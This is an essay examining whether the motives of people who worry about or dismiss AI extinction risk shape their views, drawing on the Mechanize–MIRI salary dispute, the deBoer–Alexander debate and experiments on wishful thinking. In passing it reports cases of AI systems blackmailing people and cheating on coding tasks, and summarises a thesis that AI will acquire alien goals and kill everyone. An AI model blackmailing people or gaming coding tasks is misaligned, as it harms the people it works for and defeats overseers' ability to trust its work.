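- In 2007 a congressional committee published a report on nanotechnology that discussed the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to race past ours.
- A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research, helped to found a group devoted to uploading minds.
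- Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA campus with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

These examples show that Kurzweil's predictions brought him attention and helped him raise money. They show much less about AI researchers in general. The money from Congress was for nanotechnology, and Geraci doesn't separate the effect of Kurzweil's visions from that of everybody else's lobbying. He also says that most Western robotics research doesn't depend on such visions. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought it was a very long way off or impossible. Geraci's survey found that 30% of robotics enthusiasts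 had read at least one of the books, but this doesn't show that they believed what they read.

More importantly, these visions attracted money because they promised great benefits. A roboticist applying for a grant in 2005 would have gained little by warning that his field might kill everyone.

By 2026 the situation was very different. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer complains that the most extreme views of AI dominate the news. He says even the stodgiest publications print them, and arguments that AI will exterminate us or bring about utopia are "a dime a dozen". Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, thinks that experts benefit from this. The public can't observe speculative harms directly and has to rely on specialists, who gain money and influence. Matias compares them with Cold War nuclear physicists. Because countries so rarely used nuclear weapons, policymakers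 had to depend on experts' forecasts of what would happen if they did.

The comparison is good, but it supports the critics less than Matias suggests. The physicists did gain influence from a danger that few people could judge, but the danger was also real. Governments that depend on specialists have to listen to the reassuring ones too, so an ambitious expert can become important without being alarmed.

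A wish for public respect might draw people to AI risk now, but it can't explain many of those who took it up when it was widely mocked. Critics can still argue that the work gave these people a sense of purpose, which doesn't depend on public approval. They can also argue that mockery earned them status within the group, since a small group may admire members who put up with it. But if mockery and praise both count as rewards, neither could ever be evidence against the critics' theory.

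### Living at a decisive moment

People who worry about AI risk generally think they are living through one of the most important periods in history. Wiblin conceded in 2015 that people have often thought this about their own time and usually been wrong. In September 2024, deBoer and Alexander argued about whether this belief should make us suspicious.

deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, supposed that humanity would last for 300,000 years and that a person might live for 100 of them. He worked this out as 0.33% of human history, though Alexander pointed out that it is really 0.033%. Either way, deBoer thought it a very bad bet that the most important period would fall within your own lifetime. He thought it worse still because everybody experiences the world with themselves at the centre. He listed Yudkowsky, Altman, Musk and Alexander among the offenders, and suggested they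 ask how much of their view of the future came from a need to feel important.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this reasoning works for events that are equally likely in any century, such as asteroid strikes. Other events depend on how many people are alive, and about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. Inventions and the disasters they cause depend on technological progress, which has been very uneven. The world economy has roughly tripled since deBoer was born, from $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion. Counting every tripling as equal, Alexander estimated that about 20% of all growth had happened in deBoer's lifetime. A measure based on productivity gave 15%.

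He estimated a 15% chance that the greatest technological advance so far would fall within a person's lifetime. There had been two changes on that scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubled the figure to get a roughly 30% chance that a person would live through one.

The estimate is rough because it assumes that the economy has tripled five times, to 3⁵ = 243 times its original size, which makes one tripling a fifth of all growth. Starting from an earlier, poorer time might give ten triplings and lower the share to 10%. Even a tenth of Alexander's 30% would be about 90 times the corrected version of deBoer's figure. The 30% also covers any enormous change, good or bad. For an apocalypse, Alexander suggested perhaps 7%, but he admitted that he didn't know how to do that calculation. If the world ended tomorrow, about 7% of all humans who have ever lived would be alive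 to see it, which isn't the same as a 7% chance that it will end.

His better point was that evidence should quickly override starting estimates like these. The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but anyone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number.

deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answered with a piece of history. An American who travelled from 1910 to 1960 would find that most homes now had plumbing, electricity and a refrigerator, and that far fewer babies died. An American who travelled from 1960 to 2010 would mostly find better versions of familiar things. Since progress had already slowed, he saw no reason to expect it to shoot upwards. He then returned to motives. Ordinary life is laundry and waiting for the bus, and he thought many people were yearning for a great break that would divide their lives into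 before and after.

DeBoer's account of history weakens his principle. If life changed as much between 1870 and 1970 as he says, people in 1910 who thought they lived in extraordinary times were right, even if they enjoyed thinking so. And nobody could infer from slow progress before 2010 what AI would do later. In 2024 he said people used AI systems mainly to make mediocre student essays and fantasy football logos. Two years later, the systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them.

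The yearning for a great rupture doesn't seem to be constant either. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes popular excitement about technology when coal was industry's only source of power, but almost no fear that technology would end in catastrophe. Some intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, but the public took little notice. If people always longed for a rupture, they would probably have imagined one then.

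Even if deBoer is right about what people long for, everybody shares the bias he describes. It might make the public too ready to believe in AI risk, just as the comfort of expecting tomorrow to resemble today might make them too slow to believe in it. But it can't explain why technologists in particular would worry, because nurses live in the same era as programmers and have just as many daily chores.

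## Motives for dismissing the risk

In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Alan Turing (1950) answered several objections to the idea that machines could think. One, which he called "Heads in the Sand", was that thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so we should "hope and believe" that they are impossible. Turing thought that people rarely put it so openly but that the feeling affected most of those who considered the subject, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do. He didn't try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

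Turing was explaining why people doubted that machines could think, not why they doubted that machines were dangerous. But his charge was the reverse of the one made against worried technologists, since he suspected clever people of rejecting an idea because it was unwelcome. He linked the popularity of the religious objection to the same wish for superiority, but still answered the objection on its merits. He also attributed much of the disbelief to experience. People had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of them ugly and useful for only one narrow purpose, and naturally concluded that all machines must be like that. A doubter in 1950 could have said the same things whether he was comforting himself or generalising from experience.

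The symmetry reply depends on whether people who dismiss AI risk have interests comparable to those of people who worry about it, and whether those interests affect public debate similarly. Turing's guess is not enough to establish this.

### What a doubter might gain

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists many reasons why people doubt the danger. Several involve no motive, such as not having read the literature or having seen only weak arguments for the risk. He also lists conflict of interest, which he considers unquestionable, and compares AI developers with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

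Yampolskiy's list shares a fault with some criticism of the worriers. He discounts sceptics who don't study AI as non-experts, and many who do on the grounds that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an authority on its safety. Ryan Carey complained in 2015 that worriers "can't win" whether or not they are computer scientists, and by Yampolskiy's standards most sceptics can't win either. Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person could hardly study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who believes that has to explain why some informed people are still sceptical, and a motive is a convenient explanation. But Yampolskiy works on AI safety, so a sceptic could question his motives too.

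Money is the most obvious motive. Yampolskiy points out that developers' careers, reputations and stock options depend on nobody obstructing AI, which makes it hard for them to accept that their product might need outside inspection. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, was an early doubter of the risk with a fortune at stake. One observer guessed that he dismissed the danger because his business needed people to think of software as friendly and tame. But great wealth from technology doesn't reliably produce doubt. Elon Musk was already very rich when he sat on the AI-risk panel that Matthews saw in 2015.

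Fear of regulation may lead some people to dismiss AI risk. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of about 7,000 words. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". Writing in response to political alarm doesn't make him insincere. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs found that they mostly held liberal political views but tended to oppose government regulation. People with that outlook might well resist rules for AI even if they had no money invested in it.

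Researchers may also take a warning about AI as an insult to their life's work. In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Bentley told readers, in one sentence, not to fear AI but to "marvel at the persistence and skill" of the specialists who were dedicating their lives to creating it. This sounds as if he was defending the builders as well as the technology. But pride doesn't keep every researcher from acknowledging the risk, as Geoffrey Hinton's warnings show.

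For decades, AI researchers have had a shared reason to play down dramatic claims. Early predictions about AI failed badly, and after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for the field. A second boom collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Researchers who remembered these slumps, known as AI winters, were wary of colleagues who talked about superhuman machines. In 2009, a panel of experts assembled by the field's main American society was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly design ever more intelligent machines. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely.

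The panel may have been protecting the field, or it may have learned an honest lesson from decades of failed predictions. Yampolskiy describes a clearer case. After a paper described how someone might deliberately design a malicious AI, senior researchers contacted the people who wrote it because they worried about its effect on research funding. The researchers stated this motive themselves, so we don't have to infer it. But it was a motive for keeping quiet, and they may still have thought the paper was correct. The motive should also be weaker today, when AI companies can raise enormous sums despite talk of extinction.

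Comfort, the motive Turing described, is harder to document, because people rarely admit to rejecting an idea because it upsets them. Yampolskiy quotes some critics who thought that only someone unable to understand human intelligence could imagine a computer with more wisdom or intuition than people have. They sound rather like Turing's intellectuals. But they may have reached this view by thinking hard about what intelligence is, and we can't tell from their confidence alone whether they found it comforting.

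Fear of ridicule gives people a motive to dismiss AI risk. Yampolskiy collected dozens of insults aimed at worriers and their ideas, including "paranoid", "luddite" and "crypto-religious". He thinks many AI researchers have "Terminator-aversion", meaning that they associate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood films. Matthews admitted that in 2015 he had a similar dislike of anything that seemed futuristic. But this motive depends on what other people currently find ridiculous. Now that respected newspapers publish warnings about extinction, an ambitious young researcher may be more afraid of looking complacent than of looking paranoid.

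### Intellectual and politicised scepticism

A motive can affect what people believe or only what they say in public. Yampolskiy borrows a distinction that helps separate the two from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks. In a 2018 paper, Baum defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better, while intellectual scepticism aims at understanding. The same statement can serve both purposes. Baum did not take a side on whether the sceptics were right about superintelligence.

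His main precedent was the tobacco strategy. In the 1950s, when scientists were linking smoking to cancer, the tobacco industry began claiming that the science was unsettled, so that governments would have no reason to regulate cigarettes. Other industries later did the same for acid rain, global warming and chemicals that damage the nervous system. The campaigns usually brought together companies that stood to lose money from regulation and people who opposed it on principle. They were addressing politicians and the public, so they only had to make the question look open and didn't need to convince scientists.

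Baum found nothing comparable for AI in 2018. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and they mostly weren't attacking the scholars who worried about AI risk. One sceptic, Oren Etzioni, published a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump but then apologised, which people running a tobacco-style campaign wouldn't normally do. Baum found some hints of politicisation. Some academics seemed to be protecting their field, and technology executives such as Zuckerberg and Google's Eric Schmidt had a business reason to sound reassuring. He also mentioned the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose doubts about superintelligence fitted his existing story of human progress, but said he had no evidence of Pinker's motives.

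The companies' researchers didn't generally share the executives' doubts. A survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can reason across many subjects, found only two that dismissed concerns about its risks. Baum warned that this might not last, or might not matter. ExxonMobil's scientists had confirmed that the climate was warming while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. He thought AI companies would be much more likely to act as ExxonMobil had once they had large profits that regulation could threaten.

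People in the AI industry now have much more to protect and have begun spending heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new network of political action committees that started with more than $100 million. The network opposed what its backers saw as a confusing patchwork of state AI laws. Its first public target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

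This resembles the tobacco strategy in who was paying and whom they wanted to influence. But a donor could believe that AI might be catastrophic and still spend money against state laws, because he thinks fifty different ones are a bad way to prevent a catastrophe. Brockman helped to found a company that began partly out of fear of AI. So by 2026 there was plenty of organised opposition to AI regulation, but much weaker evidence of an organised effort to persuade people that the risk isn't real. The AI industry is also divided, with some companies telling the public that AI might kill everyone, whereas no large cigarette company gave a comparable warning about its product in the 1950s.

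### Baptists and bootleggers

In a well-known attempt to use the worriers' motives against them, Andreessen (2023) compares them with the supporters of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers liked the ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In the AI version, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers want regulations that will protect them from competitors. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his complaint that the bootleggers usually win, because they are "cynical operators" and the Baptists are "naive ideologues".

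In the argument so far, many worriers are sincere. But Andreessen found their position so extreme and unscientific that he questioned their motives as well, which he said he wouldn't normally do. He wrote that some people were "paid to be doomers". AI safety researchers do draw salaries, just as cancer researchers do, but a salary can't explain a worry that came before the job.

The same suspicion applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies that could lose a lot of money if governments slowed AI down. Disconnect, a technology newsletter, retorted that his firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency and that he was now offering AI as a new story after crypto's collapse. His financial interest is a reason to check his predictions carefully, but neither that interest nor safety researchers' salaries are evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

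Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* objects that Andreessen psychoanalysed the people who worry about AI instead of addressing their concerns. It finds that only one sentence in his essay deals with the danger itself, where he says that AI has no goals and won't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. Point Nine is a venture capital firm, so like Andreessen it makes its money from technology startups.

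### The Mechanize and MIRI dispute

Critics usually make these accusations against whole industries, but in early 2026 readers of effective altruism's main forum accused particular people and gave figures.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) began the argument by criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI trained by anything like current methods will acquire goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone in pursuing them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a startup that builds tools for automating software engineering and eventually aims to make it possible to automate all valuable work.

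Barnett and his colleagues made several objections:

- The book offers almost no evidence from existing AI. An online appendix lists cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and praising Hitler, but humans do all of these things, so the cases don't point to alien goals.
- Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution, which produced humans who like ice cream. But evolution can influence a brain only through genes, while training adjusts the connections in an AI directly. Developers should therefore have much closer control over the result.
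- AI will pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, so developers can find and fix problems along the way. They won't have only one chance.
- Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory is compatible with AI systems that behave well, because a friendly manner reveals little about an AI's real goals. Barnett and his colleagues think this makes the theory impossible to test, and they compare it to theology.

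Readers can assess the arguments in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* without knowing who pays whom, but much of the discussion in the comments on the forum's copy was about money. Nick Laing thought the arguments were reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith when the people making them ran a company meant to speed up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that people who warn about the risk have a financial interest too. MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and Bouchard thought both men would probably lose their jobs if they announced the risk was very low.

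#### Checking the salaries

Bouchard's figures are right for 2024, the latest year of the charity's tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, but much too high for most earlier years. The table shows the two men's reported pay, excluding smaller benefits, beside the charity's finances.

| Year | Yudkowsky | Soares | Contributions received by MIRI | MIRI's expenses |
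|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $125,000 | $93,333 | $5.5 million | $3.7 million |
| 2021 | $166,490 | $129,916 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million |
| 2022 | $188,233 | $166,575 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million |
| 2023 | $573,477 | $206,615 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million |
| 2024 | $599,970 | $236,614 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million |

Yudkowsky's pay tripled between 2022 and 2023, to $600,000. In both 2021 and 2022, three of his colleagues earned more than he did. He had been warning about AI for about two decades before the raise, and MIRI had given up on its main research programme in 2020, so the raise can't explain how he became so pessimistic. The money could still make it harder for him to change his mind now.

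The contributions to MIRI are a problem for Bouchard's argument. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports $595,907 in contributions for 2024, slightly less than MIRI paid Yudkowsky alone. The charity spent about $5 million more than it took in that year, so it was paying salaries largely out of savings, and it ended the year with $15.2 million in net assets. Contributions had fallen by about 98% since 2021, while MIRI's public message had become more alarming. If Yudkowsky and Soares were using that message to bring in donations, they were not succeeding.

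We shouldn't read too much into the fall, because 2021 was an exceptional year and a charity with large savings may not ask for much. MIRI also depends on a few rich people. Its *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who made large gifts in 2018 and 2021, and a different one who gave at least $500,000 in 2026. A charity like this can manage without a popular message as long as it keeps the confidence of a handful of donors. If Yudkowsky changed his mind for good reasons, those donors might be pleased, or they might stop giving.

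#### What each side would lose

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, replied to Bouchard that these salaries weren't high for the AI industry. He said that a researcher on OpenAI's preparedness team started at $310,000 to $460,000, probably with another $500,000 in shares, and that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize would probably become a billionaire if his company succeeded. Another reader objected that $600,000 is obviously a lot of money. It is, but the strength of the motive depends on how much less a person would earn if he changed his mind, as it does with technologists' pay.

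For Yudkowsky, this could be almost the whole $600,000 or nearly nothing. Bouchard thought that Yudkowsky's and Soares's skills weren't transferable. Other readers pointed out that Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could go back to that work. Barnett guessed that Yudkowsky could find a job unrelated to AI risk at the same pay if he searched even moderately hard. Barnett had just criticised Yudkowsky's book and had no obvious reason to defend him, so his opinion deserves some weight, but nobody in the discussion could know what an employer would offer.

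Yudkowsky added that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency from outside MIRI. He understood that one purpose was to give him enough savings to change his mind if he needed to. But the gift couldn't protect him from losing the admiration of people who have followed him for years, which might matter to him more than the salary. Jay Bailey did nearly the opposite when he promised to give away any extra pay from an AI company, because he wanted to remove the reward for holding a belief rather than the penalty for dropping one.

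Barnett conceded that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, but said he had formed them before he had that incentive. He had publicly criticised the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, and he remembered having no plan to start an AI company until very shortly before he helped found Mechanize. He also thought that spending his time on the company would have made him richer than writing essays. Bouchard accepted this and noted that the same sort of evidence supports Yudkowsky, who also held his views before they paid well.

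As another reader, Nick K., pointed out, this shows that Barnett isn't lying, but he could still be deceiving himself. The same applies to Yudkowsky's defence.

The possible billion dollars may also influence Barnett less than it seems. Another reader made the common assumption that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. A 1% chance of earning 100 times as much then adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.05 to expected welfare, while a certainty of earning twice as much adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Both roughly double average income, but the certain raise adds about fifteen times as much welfare. If Mechanize is a long shot, a safe salary at a charity could be the stronger incentive. The calculation leaves out the pleasure of power and fame, though, and some founders clearly like long shots.

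David T, another reader, noticed that Mechanize and MIRI share a financial interest in AI being seen as important. Both earn far more than they could by having strong opinions about malaria or factory farming. Mechanize needs investors to think that AI will transform the economy, and MIRI needs donors to think that it could end the world. Neither could survive by arguing that AI will be fairly unimportant. As with the two kinds of prostate specialist, comparing Yudkowsky with Barnett can't reveal any shared tendency, in this case to exaggerate AI's importance.

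### Motivation gaps

The symmetry reply holds up fairly well so far, since people on each side have something to gain and can produce similar evidence of sincerity. It holds up less well when we ask who bothers to argue in public. In 2024 a blogger who doubts AI risk and calls himself a "proud critic" of effective altruism argued that a "motivation gap" misleads anyone who compares the two sides' arguments.

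The blogger starts with a man named Dave who has never thought about God. Two polite Christians come to his door with brochures and good answers to his questions. Dave waits for atheists to come and make their case, but none do. Online, he finds mostly crude jokes and complaints about parents from them, and he concludes that God probably exists. The blogger, himself an atheist, thinks Dave has made a mistake whether or not he is right about God, because Christians have a duty to spread their belief, while most atheists would rather spend their time on other things.

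A student who looks into AI risk today may make Dave's mistake. People who believe that everyone could die have a strong reason to write books, train speakers and prepare replies to every objection. Someone who reads the same arguments and finds them unconvincing usually goes back to what she was doing before. The blogger estimated that AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time employees, while almost no organisations existed to argue that the risk was small. He said he had earned nothing from his own sceptical articles. He wrote them partly because he enjoyed it and partly because some prominent effective altruists annoyed him. He thinks that people with such motives tend to write lazy or hostile criticism, even when they are right.

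The effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 equally careful people study the arguments and half are convinced. If one in ten of the convinced writes an essay, but only one in a hundred of the others does, a newcomer will find 50 essays warning of the danger and 5 dismissing it. Even if essays on both sides are equally good on average, there is a 10 in 11 chance that the best one will be a warning. In practice the chance would be higher, because someone who works on the subject full-time can usually write a better essay than someone who works on it at weekends.

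This weakens the symmetry reply and helps the critics. They can say that the case for AI risk looks stronger than it is because its supporters have put much more work into it. But the case could still be right. In the blogger's own example, the ozone layer, the people who worried were more motivated than those who didn't, and they were correct. A weak published case against AI risk might mean that few good sceptics have bothered to write, or that there are no good arguments to publish.

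The gap is also narrower for doubters who expect AI to be both powerful and safe than for those who think it will never amount to much and so see little at stake. Anyone who thinks that AI will cure diseases may believe that people will die for every year it is delayed, which is nearly as good a reason to write 7,000 words as the fear of extinction. Andreessen and the founders of Mechanize cared about the subject. The blogger briefly acknowledges this kind of motive when he mentions enthusiasts who are furious that worriers might delay a technological utopia.

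He expected money to narrow the gap further. Companies with billions of dollars of revenue at stake had paid people to make the sceptical argument about climate change as persuasive as possible. He thought this hadn't happened with AI because worriers hadn't yet threatened AI companies' profits and had even helped to start some of those companies. If the worriers won regulations "with teeth", he wrote, big companies might begin to fund people who debunk the risk.

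Two years later the prediction looks about half right. As he expected, the industry spent money on politics when states were turning to AI regulation. But the largest known sums went into elections, and advertisements against candidates do little to answer arguments about whether AI can be controlled. The Mechanize essay is closer to what he had in mind, a detailed sceptical case from people whose business would benefit. But Barnett was already a sceptic, so nobody had to pay him to become one. The money has probably narrowed the gap in political influence much more than the gap in published arguments.

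A funder could try to measure the gap by removing it, paying several well-informed doubters a full salary for a year to write the best case against AI risk and the same number of believers to write the best case for it. Readers with no stake in the result could then judge both without knowing anything about the writers. The blogger praises the essay prizes that effective altruists have offered for criticism of their views, but points out that a prize you might not win is a poor substitute for a salary.

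The table below lists the motives on both sides. Each is plausible for at least some members of the group, but that doesn't mean it has changed their minds. Many people have motives in both directions, and we can't assume that these cancel out.

| Group | Motives for worrying about AI risk, or saying so | Motives for dismissing it, or keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| AI company founders and investors | Making the product sound powerful; winning rules that burden competitors | Avoiding regulation and delay; protecting the value of their shares |
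| AI company staff | Feeling that safety work is important | Protecting their shares; feeling at ease about what they build |
| Academic AI researchers | Grants for safety research; public attention | Pride in their life's work; protecting the field's reputation and funding |
| Staff of AI safety charities | Salaries and donations; respect from colleagues | Relief from a frightening belief; freedom to take a better-paid job building AI |
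| Effective altruists in other fields | Acceptance by the many members who give AI high priority | Keeping money and attention for their own cause |
| Writers and public intellectuals | Readers for alarming predictions | Consistency with what they have already argued; fear of ridicule |
| The general public | The excitement of living at a decisive moment | The comfort of expecting life to go on as usual |

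## How far interests have been shown to bend beliefs

Nearly everyone in this dispute has some motive, so it matters how much a motive usually changes a person's beliefs. A large effect would be a reason to trust both sides' estimates of AI risk less, while a tiny one would mean that neither the charge of self-interest nor the reply that the other side has interests too explains much. Researchers have measured the effect in students, bankers and voters, and the results differ a good deal.

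### Wheat prices and a motorcycle accident

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to forecast the price on a later date. He assigned about half of them to be farmers, who would earn more if the price turned out high, and the rest to be bakers, who would earn more if it turned out low. Both groups saw the same twelve charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so the students had reason to give their best guess whatever their role. The price could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000, and the farmers' forecasts were on average £452 higher than the bakers'.

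The students didn't choose their roles and all had the same information, so neither selection nor differences in information can explain the gap. Pride can't explain it either, because a high wheat price doesn't reflect well on anyone. The true effect may be larger, because a cautious farmer could insure herself by forecasting a low price, which would win her the bonus when her wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted that they hadn't always reported their best guess. With them included, the gap was £390.

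Still, £452 is less than 4% of the possible range, and a student's role explained only about 2% of the variation in forecasts of the same chart. Based on a rough calculation from that 2%, a randomly chosen farmer would have made a higher forecast than a randomly chosen baker about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the roles had made no difference.

Mayraz's results don't support the common defence that an expert has too much riding on the truth to fool herself. The gap was £298 when the largest possible bonus for accuracy was £1, and £645 when it was £5. Chance could explain the increase, but the bias didn't shrink, as it should have if students were weighing the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the money it could lose them. Uncertainty made more difference, with a gap of £635 on the six charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the other six. Confident students also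 seemed to be more biased than hesitant ones, though the evidence for that is weaker.

Mayraz describes the bias with the formula q(s) ∝ p(s)e^(ψf(s)). Here p(s) is the probability a person would give to an outcome s if she didn't care about it, f(s) is what she gains if it happens, ψ measures how optimistic she is, and q(s) is the probability she ends up with. With only two possible outcomes, the bias multiplies the odds. If it multiplies them by 1.5, an unbiased estimate of 50% becomes 60%, 5% becomes 7.3%, and 0.1% becomes 0.15%.

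On this model, a modest bias can't explain the biggest disagreements about AI. To move someone from a probability of 0.1% to 10%, a bias would have to multiply the odds by about 111. But a bias can have a much larger effect if it enters at every step of an argument. Raising each of six estimates from 50% to 60% nearly triples their product.

We can't tell from the experiment how the bias grows when people have fortunes at stake, because the students stood to gain at most £12 from the price of wheat. Mayraz's formula implies that doubling the stakes should double the bias. When he halved them, the gap fell from £495 to £260, but too few students took part for him to be sure that this wasn't chance. The rule must fail at some level of stakes, because otherwise an employee with $44 million in shares would be unable to think rationally about her company.

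Applying this research to the charge also has a more basic problem. Mayraz's farmers wanted the price to be high, whereas hardly anyone wants AI to kill everybody, so ordinary wishful thinking should make people doubt AI risk. In later experiments, people identified patterns on a screen, where one type of pattern could mean a mild electric shock. Anxiety about the shock made their beliefs too optimistic, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. This supports Turing's old suspicion that people reject some ideas because they are dreadful. The charge depends on people benefiting from believing in a danger or persuading others of it, not from the danger itself.

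Not every study has found that people's interests bend their beliefs. In *Wishful betting*, Lahav and Santo (2022) gave participants a stake in particular wheat prices. The participants bet more money on the outcomes they wanted, but didn't think those outcomes were more likely. If that is the usual pattern, a person's interests may affect what she does with her money or career more than what she believes.

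#### Arguing a side

Experiments on lawsuits come closer to testing the charge of self-interested belief, because they reward people for making a case. In *Creating Convergence* by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), 98 business students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and both could earn money or marks by guessing how much a judge who had read those pages had awarded. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took.

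In 26 of the 49 pairs, the students simply read the case and made their guesses. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 more than the defendants', a gap of about 70% of the $30,560 the judge had awarded. Across the whole experiment, the 10 pairs who failed to settle had differed by an average of $41,800 before negotiating, compared with $6,562 for the 39 pairs who settled.

This effect, at more than a fifth of the sum in dispute, is much bigger than the one in the wheat experiment. The comparison is rough, but one obvious reason for the difference is that a student has very little to reinterpret in a price chart, while she can search 27 pages of testimony for everything that helps her. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), a review of this research, attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively.

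Mayraz points out that the students may have concentrated on the arguments their side would have to make, and remembered those best, without any wishful thinking. That distinction matters to psychologists, but either process could make people who argue for a living overconfident. Practice alone could have this effect on an employee of an AI safety charity who spends her working days on the arguments that AI is dangerous, or on a lobbyist for an AI company who spends his on the arguments against regulating it.

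Outside the laboratory, lawyers also overrate their own cases, but they can often choose whom to represent, so some presumably took the case because they already thought it was strong. Loyalty can have a similar effect even when no money is involved. Babcock and colleagues describe a classic study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a rough football game between their colleges and counted the fouls. For each team, students from the opposing college counted more fouls than the team's own supporters did. This study is more relevant to the claim about status and belonging than the evidence involving wheat is.

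A simple exercise reduced the bias. In the other 23 pairs, the researchers told the students that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to write down theirs. The gap between the two sides' guesses fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from chance, and only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Merely telling people about the bias had not reduced it in earlier experiments, where participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

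In much of the argument about motives in AI, each side tells the other that it is biased. On this evidence, that should be close to useless. It might do more good to ask Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize to list the three weakest points in their own positions. However, a student who has played a plaintiff for an hour can give up her side more easily than someone who has spent twenty years on theirs.

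### Bankers who bought at the top

After the American housing market crashed, many people suspected that the bankers who had turned mortgages into securities had known a crash was coming. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. A banker might mislead clients to earn a bonus, but he has no reason to go against his own beliefs about the market when he buys or sells his own home.

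Researchers took 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They used public records to trace every home these managers had bought or sold, and for comparison did the same for 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. House prices in twenty large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011.

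The managers didn't get out in time. The table shows what homeowners in each group did in 2005, near the top of the market.

| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Managers bought significantly more than analysts in the statistical sense, but the difference between managers and lawyers was not significant. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was worse, than in New York. Between 2000 and 2010, trading houses instead of keeping the ones they started with cost managers about 2.7 percentage points more than it cost analysts. Managers who sold mortgage securities, the ones most likely to have had something to hide, lost more by trading than those who bought them.

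So most of these managers apparently believed in the boom they were selling. This is a useful precedent for the accusations against AI companies, because it shows that people can sincerely hold a false belief that makes them a great deal of money. Expertise may not help much either, since these managers priced mortgages for a living and still did no better with their own houses than people who didn't.

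Showing that the money caused the belief is much harder. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between possible reasons for the managers' unawareness. Bonuses may have biased them. People who expected house prices to collapse may have avoided careers in mortgages. Or the managers may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the information they had, which turned out to be wrong. The managers were also getting richer, and people who get richer tend to buy bigger houses. The average income they reported when buying a home rose from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. The analysts' incomes also rose, but by less.

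The managers whose living depended on the housing boom failed to see the danger in it. If AI resembles housing in this respect, we would expect people who profit from AI to worry too little about it, which would support those who worry.

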